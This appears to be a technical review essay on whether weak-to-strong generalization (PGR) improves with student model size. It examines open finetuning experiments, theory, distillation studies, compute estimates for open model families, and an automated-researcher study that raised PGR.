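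The result depended on written reasoning. When the models learned to give only the final answer on GSM8K, the student scored 13.6%, below its supervisor's 14.6%, although the ceiling was 30.9%. Shi and colleagues suggest that intermediate steps let the student check the work and learn how to break a problem down, even when the supervisor's answer is wrong. A trend with student size on short-answer tasks may therefore not hold on tasks with long answers.

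### Conversation, where naive finetuning fails

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports that larger students improve more, but also that wider gaps between supervisor and student lead to smaller improvements. These two trends seem to contradict each other. The students follow open-ended instructions and are scored by the share of their answers that a judge model prefers to those of a reference model.

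Both findings concern the paper's own method, which starts from two versions of the weak model, one before and one after training on preferences. The weak model writes answers for the student by giving each possible next token the score

(1 − α) · log(p_after / p_before) + α · log(p_after),

where p_before and p_after are the two versions' probabilities for that token. The first term favours tokens that preference training has made more likely. Suppose α is 0.5 and the version after training gives token A a probability of 0.5 and token B a probability of 0.4. Ordinary decoding would choose A. If the earlier version gave A 0.5 and B 0.2, the scores are −0.35 for A and −0.11 for B, so the method chooses B. The student first learns to imitate these answers and then learns to prefer them to its own.

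The apparent contradiction arises because one comparison changes only the supervisor, while the other changes both models. The paper's example of a wider gap keeps a 7B student and replaces a 7B supervisor with a 1.5B one. Its example of a larger student compares a 3B supervisor and 7B student with a 1.5B supervisor and 3B student. This second comparison can't show that student size was responsible, because the larger student also has a larger supervisor, and the paper's other finding is that a better supervisor helps.

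A direct test would compare the 3B and 7B students under the 1.5B supervisor, and the experiments include both pairs. But the paper measures improvement from each student's own starting score and reports no ceiling score, so its results can't be converted into PGR.

Naive finetuning did badly on this task. The table gives average scores over two benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B, with a Qwen2.5-3B supervisor.

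| Training of the 7B student | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| Answers from the 3B model before preference training | 23.4 |
| The same, with the auxiliary confidence loss | 25.3 |
| Answers from the 3B model after preference training | 35.9 |
| The paper's own method | 52.7 |

The 3B supervisor scored about 23 before preference training and 37.8 after it. Naive finetuning on answers from the weaker version lowered the student's score almost exactly to the supervisor's. With the stronger version, the student ended slightly below its supervisor. A Llama student showed the same pattern, falling from 26.5 to 14.1 after training on answers from the weaker version of its supervisor.

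One possible reason is that a written answer contains far more to imitate than a choice between two options. The student learns the supervisor's style, length and level of detail along with the content, and all of these can affect the judge's assessment. If so, a trend from classification may poorly predict how models behave when they learn from long answers.

### Eight skills at once

Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, come close to the design needed to test whether weak-to-strong generalization improves with model size. They trained students with 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters under a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. The training data covered eight skills, including mathematics, planning, fact-checking and commonsense reasoning, and a separate weak model supplied the labels for each skill.

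In this comparison they plot average accuracy and discuss how it improves with a better supervisor, but they don't draw a conclusion about larger students with the same supervisor. They state that gains are more pronounced when models are smaller, but this refers to a series of pairs in which both models grow: 0.5B supervising 1.8B, 1.8B supervising 4B, and 4B supervising 7B. The student is 3.6 times as large as its supervisor in the first pair and only 1.75 times as large in the last, so a smaller gain in the last pair may just mean that there was less to gain.

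In other experiments in the study, Zhou and colleagues gave the student worse labels for one skill, and its performance on the others barely changed. Removing some skills from training also did little harm to performance on the rest. If skills are this independent, PGR could rise with student size on some and fall on others, and an average over all eight would not show this.

They also tested whether a student could improve further by training on its own labels. This made the student worse at all three sizes. EleutherAI saw no consistent improvement from relabeling with an 8-billion-parameter student, so these results provide no evidence that a larger student makes self-training work.

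### The trends side by side

The table lists the comparisons that keep the supervisor's size fixed, all of which use naive finetuning. The table covers only a sample of the open work, so it can't show how common such experiments are.

| Source | Supervisor | Students | Task | Runs | PGR, smallest to largest student | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B | QuaRTz | 3 | 5%, 5%, 2%, 3% | Flat; supervisor at chance |
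| Agrawal and colleagues | Pythia 410M | 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B | QuaRTz | 3 | −75%, −36%, −17% | Rises, but below zero |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Pythia 410M | 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B | QuaRTz, hard | 3 | −7%, 18%, 18% | Rises, then flat |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B | ARC | 3 | 59%, 52%, 66%, 60% | Flat; supervisor at chance |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Pythia 410M | 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B | ARC | 3 | 34%, 49%, 40% | Unclear; labels at chance |
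| Zhou and colleagues | 0.5B | 1.8B, 4B, 7B | Eight skills | – | Accuracy only | Not stated |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen 1.8B | 7B, 14B | SciQ | – | 56%, 49% | Falls |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen 1.8B | 7B, 14B | PAWS | – | 38%, 45% | Rises |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen 1.8B | 7B, 14B | Justice | – | 38%, 42% | Rises |
| Jeon and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7B, 14B | Amazon reviews | 3 | 30%, 50% | Rises |
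| Jeon and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Meditron 7B, 70B | Medical questions | 3 | 18%, 18% | Flat |

No row with three or more students and a supervisor clearly better than guessing shows PGR either falling steadily or rising steadily from a positive value. The Pythia results therefore neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's trend on language tasks.

Across the five two-student comparisons, PGR is on average about 5 percentage points higher for the larger student, with a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the true change could be zero. Most of the increase comes from the Amazon reviews. Without them, the average increase is about 1 point.

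Accuracy is more consistent. In all five comparisons, the larger student scored higher and gained more over its supervisor. Its ceiling was also higher, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling grew by a factor similar to that of the gain. On the justice task, the gain grew by 38% and the gap by 25%. On SciQ, the gain grew by 37% and the gap by 56%. So far, the results with useful supervisors fit a pattern in which a larger student recovers about the same share of a larger gap.

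Four of these five comparisons only double the student's size, and a slow rise in PGR would be hard to see over such a short range. A better test could use existing data. On QuaRTz, Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 74% and that the 7B model's ceiling was 89%, although the smallest Pythia models could only guess. That leaves a gap of almost 15 points at 7B, so Qwen2.5-1.5B could label the same set of questions for every student from 7B upwards.

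## What theory and distillation studies predict about student size

The open experiments don't settle whether PGR rises, falls or stays flat as the student grows. Theory might narrow this down, but most theorists have tried to explain why a student beats its supervisor at all, so their results involve student size only indirectly. They also usually work with squared error instead of accuracy, so PGR becomes (weak error − student error) / (weak error − ceiling error).

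### The gain depends on disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, link the student's gain to how far it ends up from the weak labels. For tasks where the model predicts a number, they prove that under certain conditions

student error ≤ weak error − misfit,

where the misfit is the mean squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the misfit is 0.18, the student's error is at most 0.22.

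The proof treats each predictor as a point and the mean squared difference between two predictors as the squared distance between their points. Training takes the student to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. If the reachable points form a convex set, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members, and the truth is one of them, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the misfit plus the student's error.

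A student that finetunes only its last layer meets the convexity condition, but full finetuning generally doesn't, and the theorem doesn't cover classification. The theorem also assumes unlimited weak labels and a student that can represent the truth exactly. Charikar and colleagues relax these last two assumptions, but this adds error terms. The terms for limited data shrink only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. When the researchers predicted a chemical property of molecules using eight small supervisors, the student's error exceeded weak error minus misfit every time, by 0.04 to 0.17. The supervisor with the lowest difference between weak error and misfit still produced the best student.

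If every student can represent the truth, the ceiling error is zero at every size and PGR is at least misfit / weak error. A larger student that can represent everything a smaller one can will fit the weak labels at least as well, so its misfit is no larger and this lower bound on PGR falls or stays the same. For linear students, PGR equals misfit / weak error, so PGR itself falls or stays the same. A student large enough to represent its supervisor exactly has a misfit of zero and a PGR of zero.

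OpenAI's larger students instead agreed less with their supervisors. Either larger language models differ from smaller ones in more than capacity, or training ended long before the students fit their supervisors' labels as closely as they could.

### Four students of increasing size

A small example shows what happens when the ceiling also changes. Suppose the data contain four uncorrelated patterns, and the target depends only on the first three.

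| Pattern | Contribution to the target's variance | Supervisor's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.18 |

The supervisor misses pattern 3 entirely and wrongly includes pattern 4 in its answer. Its total error is 0.40. Each student trains on unlimited weak labels until it fits them as well as it can, so it copies the supervisor on the patterns it can represent and leaves out the others. Its error is the supervisor's error on the patterns it can represent, plus the target variance of the others. The ceiling error includes only that variance.

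| Patterns the student has | Student error | Ceiling error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22 | 0.10 | 60% |
| 1 to 3 | 0.22 + 0 = 0.22 | 0 | 45% |
| 1 to 4 | 0.40 + 0 = 0.40 | 0 | 0% |

PGR rises and then falls. If a new pattern contributes a to the target's variance and the supervisor's squared error on it is b, adding the pattern raises PGR exactly when

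b / a < 1 − PGR.

For pattern 2, b / a is 0.1 and PGR starts at 0, so PGR rises. For pattern 3, b / a is 1 and PGR starts at 0.6, so PGR falls even though the student's error doesn't change. Pattern 4 adds nothing to the target and can only lower PGR. Growth therefore raises PGR when the student gains abilities where the supervisor's labels are fairly good, and the higher PGR already is, the better those labels must be.

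Larger pretrained models may also represent the data differently, instead of just adding patterns. Suppose a small model has patterns 1, 2 and 4, and a larger one has 1, 2 and 3. The small student's error is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so its PGR is 0, while the larger student's PGR is 45%. Here PGR rises with size because the larger model cannot represent the supervisor's worst mistake. Xue and colleagues' theory, in which a student copies only the errors it can represent, gives the same result.

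Size doesn't guarantee a better representation. In one simulation, Charikar and colleagues pretrained an eight-layer student and a two-layer supervisor on only five tasks with 250 examples each. The supervisor learned the better representation, and the student trained on its labels was less accurate than the supervisor. They conclude that the stronger model should be defined as the one with the better representation.

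### Width and regularization

Real students have limited data, and how strongly they are regularized matters as much as their size. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this with models that compute fixed random features of the input and learn only how to weight them. The number of features is the model's width. A ridge penalty regularizes the model by discouraging large weights.

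Some theory studies examine how fast errors shrink as n, the number of correct labels used to train the supervisor, grows. If the error is proportional to n^−γ, a larger exponent γ means the error shrinks faster. A student's best possible exponent equals that of an optimally tuned supervisor, so a student can improve on its supervisor's exponent only if the supervisor has the wrong width or penalty.

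Each model learns roughly the n^z strongest patterns in the data, where the tightest of three limits (its width, its number of labels and its penalty) sets z. Wu and colleagues prove that the student's error can shrink faster with n than the supervisor's only if the student has the smaller z. The student then learns fewer patterns than its supervisor, which filters out some of the supervisor's errors. When noise in the supervisor's own training labels causes most of its error, some choice of student width and penalty always makes the student's error shrink faster. The student's error can even shrink at the best possible rate when the supervisor's doesn't shrink with n at all.

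In the case closest to OpenAI's experiment, the supervisor is weak because it is small. Our example has n = 100,000, a supervisor with 10 features (n^0.2), and a student that gets 100,000 weak labels. We assume that the k-th pattern has strength k^−2 and contributes k^−5 to the target's variance. The formulas of Wu and colleagues then give the supervisor an exponent of 0.4. The table shows the results for increasingly wide students, each with the best penalty for its width. The PGR values treat n^−γ as the exact error, so only their direction is meaningful.

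| Student features | Student exponent | Ceiling exponent | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (n^0.3) | 0.475 | 0.6 | 64% |
| 100 (n^0.4) | 0.55 | 0.7 | 85% |
| 1,000 (n^0.6) | 0.571 | 0.8 | 87% |

PGR rises with width and then levels off, but only with a strong penalty. With a weak one, each of these students learns more patterns than its supervisor, and its exponent stays at 0.4, so its error shrinks no faster than the supervisor's at any width, even though the ceiling keeps improving. Choosing the penalty by how well the student matches held-out weak labels would tend to make it too weak, because the closest match is a copy of the supervisor.

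Early stopping can have the same effect as a penalty. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a student of infinite width with unlimited weak labels. When errors are scaled so that the target's variance is 1, their formulas imply that the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's can fall to 0.01 at best. This gives a PGR of 90%, since the ceiling error of an infinitely wide student is zero. Without early stopping, the student reproduces its supervisor and PGR is 0. Oliveira and Paquette expect the same results for finite students that are large enough to learn the target, but leave the proof to future work. If they are right, PGR would stop changing with student size beyond that point.

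### The number of weak labels

A shortage of weak labels can also stop a student from copying its supervisor completely. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* isolates this effect by removing the ridge penalty and early stopping. In its simplest setting, student and supervisor are the same kind of linear model, and the student trains until it fits its weak labels exactly. With 200 labels and 1,000 input dimensions, the student can learn only about 200 directions and leaves the rest at zero. If the missing directions contain more of the supervisor's error than of the useful signal, the student does better than its supervisor.

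The number of labels therefore has to be intermediate, because the student misses too much of the signal with too few labels and also learns the supervisor's noise with too many. The helpful range can be one interval, two separate intervals, or any number of labels below the number of dimensions, depending on the noise and how quickly the patterns weaken.

In a second setting, the student is larger than the supervisor because it has more random features. The scarcer of weak labels and student features determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. Adding more of the other only reduces estimation noise.

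- **Features are scarce.** The student beats its supervisor only above a certain width, and more weak labels help.
- **Labels are scarce.** The student beats its supervisor only if the number of labels lies within a bounded range. A wider student has less estimation noise but doesn't filter out more of the supervisor's error.

As width increases, students trained on the same weak labels can move from the first case to the second. The gain over the supervisor would then appear at some width and change little beyond it, though with many more labels every student might fall into the first case. These results concern the gain, and if it stayed flat while the ceiling kept improving, PGR would fall.

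Distillation can test the upper limit on labels at a much larger scale. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. Developers usually use it to train small models from large ones, but in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) also tried students larger than their teachers. The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens, and the students' loss did not include the correct next tokens.

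Students larger than their teachers sometimes beat them, but only with a limited amount of distillation data. As Busbridge and colleagues increased the data from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens, the larger student overtook its teacher and then got worse until its loss matched the teacher's. They attribute this to the student imitating its teacher perfectly, which Burns and colleagues had also expected from a student with enough data.

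With unlimited data, PGR would therefore be 0 for every student larger than its teacher, so it would not change with size. With less data, training every student on the same number of tokens could leave one near its best performance and another past it. If larger students learn faster per token, they would pass their best performance sooner, and PGR measured at a single token count would appear to fall with size.

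The scaling law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to these runs can't determine whether PGR rises or falls with student size. It gives the student's loss as the teacher's loss plus a positive term that shrinks as student size and data increase. The predicted loss is therefore never below the teacher's, even though some of the students had lower loss than their teachers.

### Better pretraining, or a larger model?

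In the theory of Yao and colleagues, the student's success depends on how close pretraining brings it to the right answer before it sees any weak labels. The student has to find one direction in a space with a large number of dimensions, d. A random starting direction has a correlation of about 1/√d with the correct one, or 0.001 for a million dimensions. From such a start, if the number of training examples is proportional to d, even a model trained on correct labels learns almost nothing.

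Pretraining can place the student much closer. If D is the student's distance from the correct direction, then within a certain region around it

pull towards the correct direction ≥ μD² − φD.

Here μ reflects how strongly correct labels would guide the student, and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can skew that guidance. The right-hand side is positive only while D is greater than φ / μ. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, for example, the student is sure to keep improving until D falls to 0.2, after which the supervisor's errors can cancel the guidance. The student therefore improves early and then plateaus. Yao and colleagues proved that the region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the correct direction, depending on the network's activation function, but in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

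The student's size appears in neither μ nor φ. Any student that starts inside the region has the same guarantee, and a model trained on correct labels doesn't face the plateau that weak labels cause. PGR should therefore be about the same for all sufficiently pretrained students. If only the larger models in a series start inside the region, PGR would jump at some size and then stay flat.

The abrupt onset of weak-to-strong generalization in the Pythia and OLMo snapshots fits the idea of a threshold. Yao and colleagues also found that weak-to-strong performance was higher in snapshots that encoded concepts more clearly as directions in their internal activations. But snapshots of one model differ in how much data it has seen, not in its size, and pretraining compute increases with both. Since OpenAI reports only compute, outsiders can't tell how much of its trend comes from larger models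 and how much from more training data.

### The same student can look better or worse

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) varied teacher and student size while holding pretraining data fixed. They pretrained four sizes of the Llama 3 architecture, from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens. They then trained new students on the same amount of text, using a loss that combined predicting the correct next token with matching a teacher's probabilities.

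The table shows the pairs in which the teacher is smaller than the student. Each figure compares the student with a model of the same size that trained only on correct tokens, and a positive figure means the student did better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. In-domain text comes from the same source as the training data.

| Teacher | Student | In-domain perplexity | Out-of-domain perplexity | Benchmark accuracy |
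|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 1.7B | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 0.7B | 3.8B | −1.8% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 0.7B | 8B | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |
| 1.7B | 3.8B | −0.3% | +2.7% | +0.1% |
| 1.7B | 8B | −1.9% | +3.4% | +0.6% |
| 3.8B | 8B | −0.6% | +4.8% | +1.8% |

On in-domain text, a given teacher harms larger students more, and every smaller teacher makes the 8B student worse. Out of domain, all six students benefit, including the 8B, but the benefit shows no consistent trend with student size.

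These figures compare the student with the ceiling instead of the teacher, so they are not PGR. A positive figure would mean a PGR above 100%. For in-domain text, Lu and Liu also report perplexities that allow a rough equivalent of PGR to be calculated. With the 0.7B teacher, it falls from about 99% for the 1.7B student to 96% for the 3.8B student and 95% for the 8B student.

These values are so high mainly because the students learned from correct tokens too. Lu and Liu tried six weights for the teacher's part of the loss and report the best one for each type of test. The best weight for all six in-domain results was 0.2, the lowest they tried, so the correct tokens had a weight of 0.8. A lower weight would probably have reduced the harm, since a weight of zero is ordinary pretraining. The in-domain decline is good evidence that a small teacher's predictions become less useful to a larger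 student, but much weaker evidence about students that never see correct labels.

### What a size sweep has to hold fixed

These results disagree on whether PGR rises or falls with student size because they hold different things fixed. Giving every student the same weak labels doesn't isolate the effect of size, since the number of labels may limit a large student but not a small one. Researchers should repeat the sweep with several label counts and record each student's results throughout training. If PGR rises with size at one count and falls at another, the trend depends on the amount of data as much as on the models.

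Regularization has a similar problem, because the same penalty can work well at one model width but be too weak at another. A fixed penalty and one tuned for each size may therefore give opposite trends, so both are worth reporting. Within a model family, comparing snapshots that have seen the same amount of pretraining data would separate the effect of size from that of training progress. Every student should be tested on data from the same source as the weak labels, with any out-of-domain tests reported separately.

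Even well-controlled theory and distillation studies differ in several ways from finetuning a language model on weak labels. Most of the theories keep the student's features fixed and measure squared error, whereas full finetuning changes the features and is usually scored by accuracy. The distillation students start from random weights, so they have no pretrained knowledge for weak labels to elicit. They also learn from billions of detailed predictions, compared with 50,000 labels for each of OpenAI's chess students. Distillation is therefore a better test of how imitation grows with data than of whether larger pretrained models are easier to supervise.

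## Whether open models are large enough to test the claim

OpenAI's largest student was GPT-4, while the open sweeps with three or more students stop at 7 billion parameters. A defender of the growth claim can object that the models in these sweeps are too small to test it. A flat or mixed trend among small models wouldn't refute a rise that OpenAI measured over a much wider range of sizes.

The objection is plausible because some effects appear only above a certain size. In OpenAI's experiments, the auxiliary confidence loss slightly hurt small students and helped large ones. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) found a similar threshold in open models. About 45% of the way through training, accuracy on tasks involving certain terms began to correlate with how often those terms occur in the pretraining data, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. A study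 that stopped at 1.4 billion would have largely missed this effect, and the largest Pythia student in the open sweeps has 2.8 billion.

However, Burns and colleagues say one advantage of their setup is that it works with any pair of models, so researchers can study scaling laws without expensive state-of-the-art ones. The objection that open models are too small would also rule out favourable results, since a clear rise with size among small open students would then be weak evidence about GPT-4. The objection's strength depends on where open models fall on OpenAI's scale and how much of it they cover.

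### Compute ranges of the open families

A model's pretraining compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's pretraining compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the training hardware and duration, and labels the estimate low-precision. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's series starts near 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP.

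| Family | Sizes | Compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's compute | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's series | Not published | 2.1 × 10^18 to 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.00001% to 100% | 10,000,000 |
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 3.4 × 10^19 to 2.0 × 10^22 | 0.00016% to 0.1% | 600 |
| GPT-2 | 124M to 1.5B | – | – | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 72B | 5.4 × 10^22 to 7.8 × 10^24 | 0.26% to 37% | 144 |
| Llama 3 | 8B to 405B | 7.2 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.4% to 181% | 53 |

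The GPT-2 ratio assumes that all four models trained on the same amount of text. The Qwen2.5 row assumes that every size trained on all 18 trillion tokens of the dataset in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The Llama figures come from Epoch AI.

No single open family comes close to OpenAI's range of seven orders of magnitude. GPT-2 covers about one, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 about two, and Pythia nearly three. Together, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 cover most of OpenAI's range and extend beyond its top. Joining them into one curve would mix the effect of size with differences in data and design, but researchers could measure the trend within each family and check whether the direction is the same.

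### Parameters, embeddings and tokens

The Pythia row depends on whether embedding parameters are counted. Embeddings are the two tables a language model uses to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, and they make up most of a very small model. Pythia also has a 14M version, which has 14,067,712 parameters, only 1,189,888 of them outside the embeddings, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). From this model to the 12B one, compute grows about 850-fold if embeddings are counted and about 9,500-fold if they aren't. The true figure is in between, because the model multiplies by the output table but only looks up entries in the input table.

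Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving embeddings out when measuring model size, as the table above does. This changes the spacing between models as well as the total range. Pythia 160M is 2.3 times the size of 70M in total parameters but 4.5 times without embeddings, while 1B is about 2.5 times the size of 410M in total parameters and 2.7 times without embeddings. A trend among the smallest models can therefore look steeper when plotted against total parameters than when embeddings are left out.

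Differences in training data also make comparisons by model size ambiguous. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so compute rises roughly in proportion to parameters, but other families are less regular. According to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the 0.5B model trained on 12 trillion tokens and the larger dense models on 7 trillion. The 1.5B model therefore has three times as many parameters as the 0.5B but only 1.75 times the training compute. The two datasets also differ in quality, because the larger one was filtered less strictly.

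Across model families, ranking by parameters can give a different order than ranking by training compute. Qwen3-4B has half as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but used more compute, about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to the estimates in *UberWeb* (2026). OpenAI's axis uses compute, so Qwen3-4B would be the larger student on it.

### Where Llama 3 8B belongs on OpenAI's axis

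EleutherAI needed to place its own pair of models on that axis to judge whether its weak result with the confidence loss agreed with OpenAI's. It assumed that developers increase training tokens in proportion to parameters, which makes compute proportional to parameters squared, and that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters. Llama 3 8B then has

(8 billion / 2 trillion)² = 0.004² = 0.000016

of GPT-4's compute, or 0.0016%. On that basis EleutherAI circled an area of OpenAI's plot where the confidence loss makes little difference.

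Meta (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on up to 15 trillion tokens, so its compute is about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. This is 3.4% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, roughly 2,100 times the 0.0016% that EleutherAI's rule gives. The rule's figure would even put Llama 3 8B below Pythia 410M, which used about 0.0026% of GPT-4's compute.

The assumption that training tokens grow with parameters holds for compute-optimal training, which gets the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget. One set of estimates in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives 20 billion tokens for a 1B-parameter model and about 220 billion for a 10B one. Meta puts the optimum for an 8B model at about 200 billion tokens, but it trained Llama 3 8B on 75 times as many. Training small models far past this point is worthwhile because they are cheaper to run.

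GPT-4 accounts for the remaining factor of almost 30. A 2-trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token and had the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the compute-optimal 8B model would need about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, far above Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4 may use only some of its parameters for each token, as mixture-of-experts models do, in which case its compute would be lower than its total parameter count suggests. EleutherAI's figure of 2 trillion could also be wrong.

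The corrected placement doesn't depend on a precise estimate of GPT-4's training compute. If the true figure were three times higher or lower than Epoch AI's, Llama 3 8B would have used about 1% or 10% as much compute as GPT-4. Compute somewhat overstates the model's ability, since Meta acknowledges that a larger model could reach the same performance with less training compute. When Epoch AI tested a method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the method estimated 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B, which is half the true figure but still 1.7% of GPT-4's compute.

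### The open tests are too narrow

Llama 3 8B used 3.4% as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, while the largest model below GPT-4 in OpenAI's chess experiments used about 2.5%. If OpenAI used the same models in its language experiments, Llama 3 8B had more pretraining compute than every OpenAI student except GPT-4.

OpenAI's results would predict only a small improvement from the confidence loss for a small student, but EleutherAI's student wasn't small by OpenAI's measure. Its weak result may have more to do with the strength of the supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B. If that model trained on all 3 trillion tokens of its generation's data, it used about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, and the student used about 80 times as much. OpenAI saw the largest benefit when the student's and supervisor's compute differed by many orders of magnitude.

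The other open students are spread widely along the axis. The Pythia students of Agrawal and colleagues, from 410M to 2.8B, lie between about 0.003% and 0.02%, so the objection that they are too small has some merit. Their supervisors are also uninformative, which is a separate problem. The Qwen2.5 students of Jeon and colleagues lie at about 3.6% and 7%, and the 70B Llama 3 student of Shi and colleagues lies at 30%. These are high enough, but each experiment covers a tiny part of the range, because the two Qwen2.5 students differ by only a factor of two and the Llama experiment has only one student.

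A slow trend is very hard to detect over a narrow range. Suppose PGR rises by 5 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, or 35 points over OpenAI's whole range. Doubling the student's compute would then add only 1.5 points. If test noise were the only source of variation, with 1,000 items per task and gaps of 0.20, a study would need more than 500 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Going from Qwen2.5-1.5B to 72B would add about 8 points, which a study could detect with fewer than 20 tasks under the same assumptions. If the true rise also varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, it would need about 60.

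OpenAI's wide range is therefore an advantage if the rise is steady. If most of the rise happens near GPT-4, the top of the range matters more, and OpenAI has little data there. It had only one student above 2.5% of GPT-4's compute, while Qwen2.5 has four, at about 3.6%, 7%, 16% and 37%.

### Are only laboratories able to run a clean sweep?

The case for leaving this experiment to the laboratories is that no open series of models is both well controlled and powerful. Pythia is well controlled, with the same data in the same order for every size, but its largest model used a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Llama 3 reaches GPT-4's level, but it includes only three models that Meta trained in broadly comparable ways. A laboratory can train as many intermediate sizes as it needs and knows exactly how they differ.

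Laboratories have built longer private series. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 13 sizes of Google's LaMDA, from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters. Their training compute ranges from 3.3 × 10^18 to 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude. But models in a private series may differ in more than size. The LaMDA models trained on between 132 billion and 674 billion tokens, and the 453M model used slightly less compute than the 262M one. Burns and colleagues don't say how many tokens they trained each of their models on.

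The argument that open models are not capable enough to test the claim is weaker than it was in 2023. Meta released both the pretrained and finetuned versions of its 405B model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the model's quality as comparable to GPT-4's on many tasks. Its pretraining used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.8 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Researchers outside OpenAI can therefore train a student with as much pretraining compute as OpenAI's largest, and use the same model to measure the ceiling.

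The main obstacle to such an experiment is memory. Training the 405B model for two passes over 50,000 examples of 200 tokens each means processing 20 million tokens. This takes about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, not much more than pretraining Pythia 70M. But the weights alone take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and full finetuning needs several times that to store gradients and other values used in training. LoRA would reduce the memory needed, although the smaller students would then need LoRA too for a fair comparison.

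Of the open families, Qwen2.5 offers the best compromise between range and number of sizes. Its developers released pretrained base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. If the smallest model is the supervisor, the other six can be students, and the largest student took 48 times as much compute to train as the smallest student. Llama 3 could then add three students and extend the test to GPT-4's level.

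Newer families don't clearly improve on this. *UberWeb* lists Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 36 trillion tokens. These models are well matched, but their sizes span less than a factor of five. Other recent models in the same comparison, such as SmolLM3 and Granite 4.0, appear at one size each. Pythia is more than three years old, but *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* still uses it for comparisons across sizes.

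A Qwen2.5 sweep would also be flawed, because the models differ in more than size. The technical report gives the size of the dataset but not the number of tokens each model was trained on, and these may differ, as they did in the previous generation, Qwen2. The 3B model also has more layers than the 7B, 36 compared with 28. Pythia has a similar irregularity, with 24 layers at 410M and 16 at 1B.

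The models' pretraining data are a more serious problem. The Qwen2 developers mixed instruction data covering many tasks into pretraining, and say they did the same for earlier Qwen models. The Qwen2.5 data include text written by finetuned models. A base model already trained to answer questions may need very little help from a weak supervisor. This would raise PGR, perhaps by different amounts at different sizes. OpenAI's students may have had a similar advantage. Testing on newer tasks would help, as would measuring each student's accuracy before finetuning.

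### Moving a method from a small student to a large one

Anthropic's work on automated researchers is relevant to a different question about scale, whether a training method that works on a small student also works on a large one. Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 their own workspaces, a shared forum and a server that returned the PGR of each submission. They chose Qwen3-4B as the student, with a 0.5B supervisor, because the gap between the two was large, the supervisor did better than chance, and each finetuning run took less than two hours.

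The agents worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, to raise PGR on chat preferences from the human baseline of 0.23 to 0.97. The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to other tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives the results.

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Coding |
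|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The second method | – | 0.75 | Worse than without it |

Wen and colleagues say the second method failed because it relies on what the student can do without training. The untrained student's predictions were much weaker on code than on mathematics. Neither model's size changed, so changing the task alone was enough to make the method fail.

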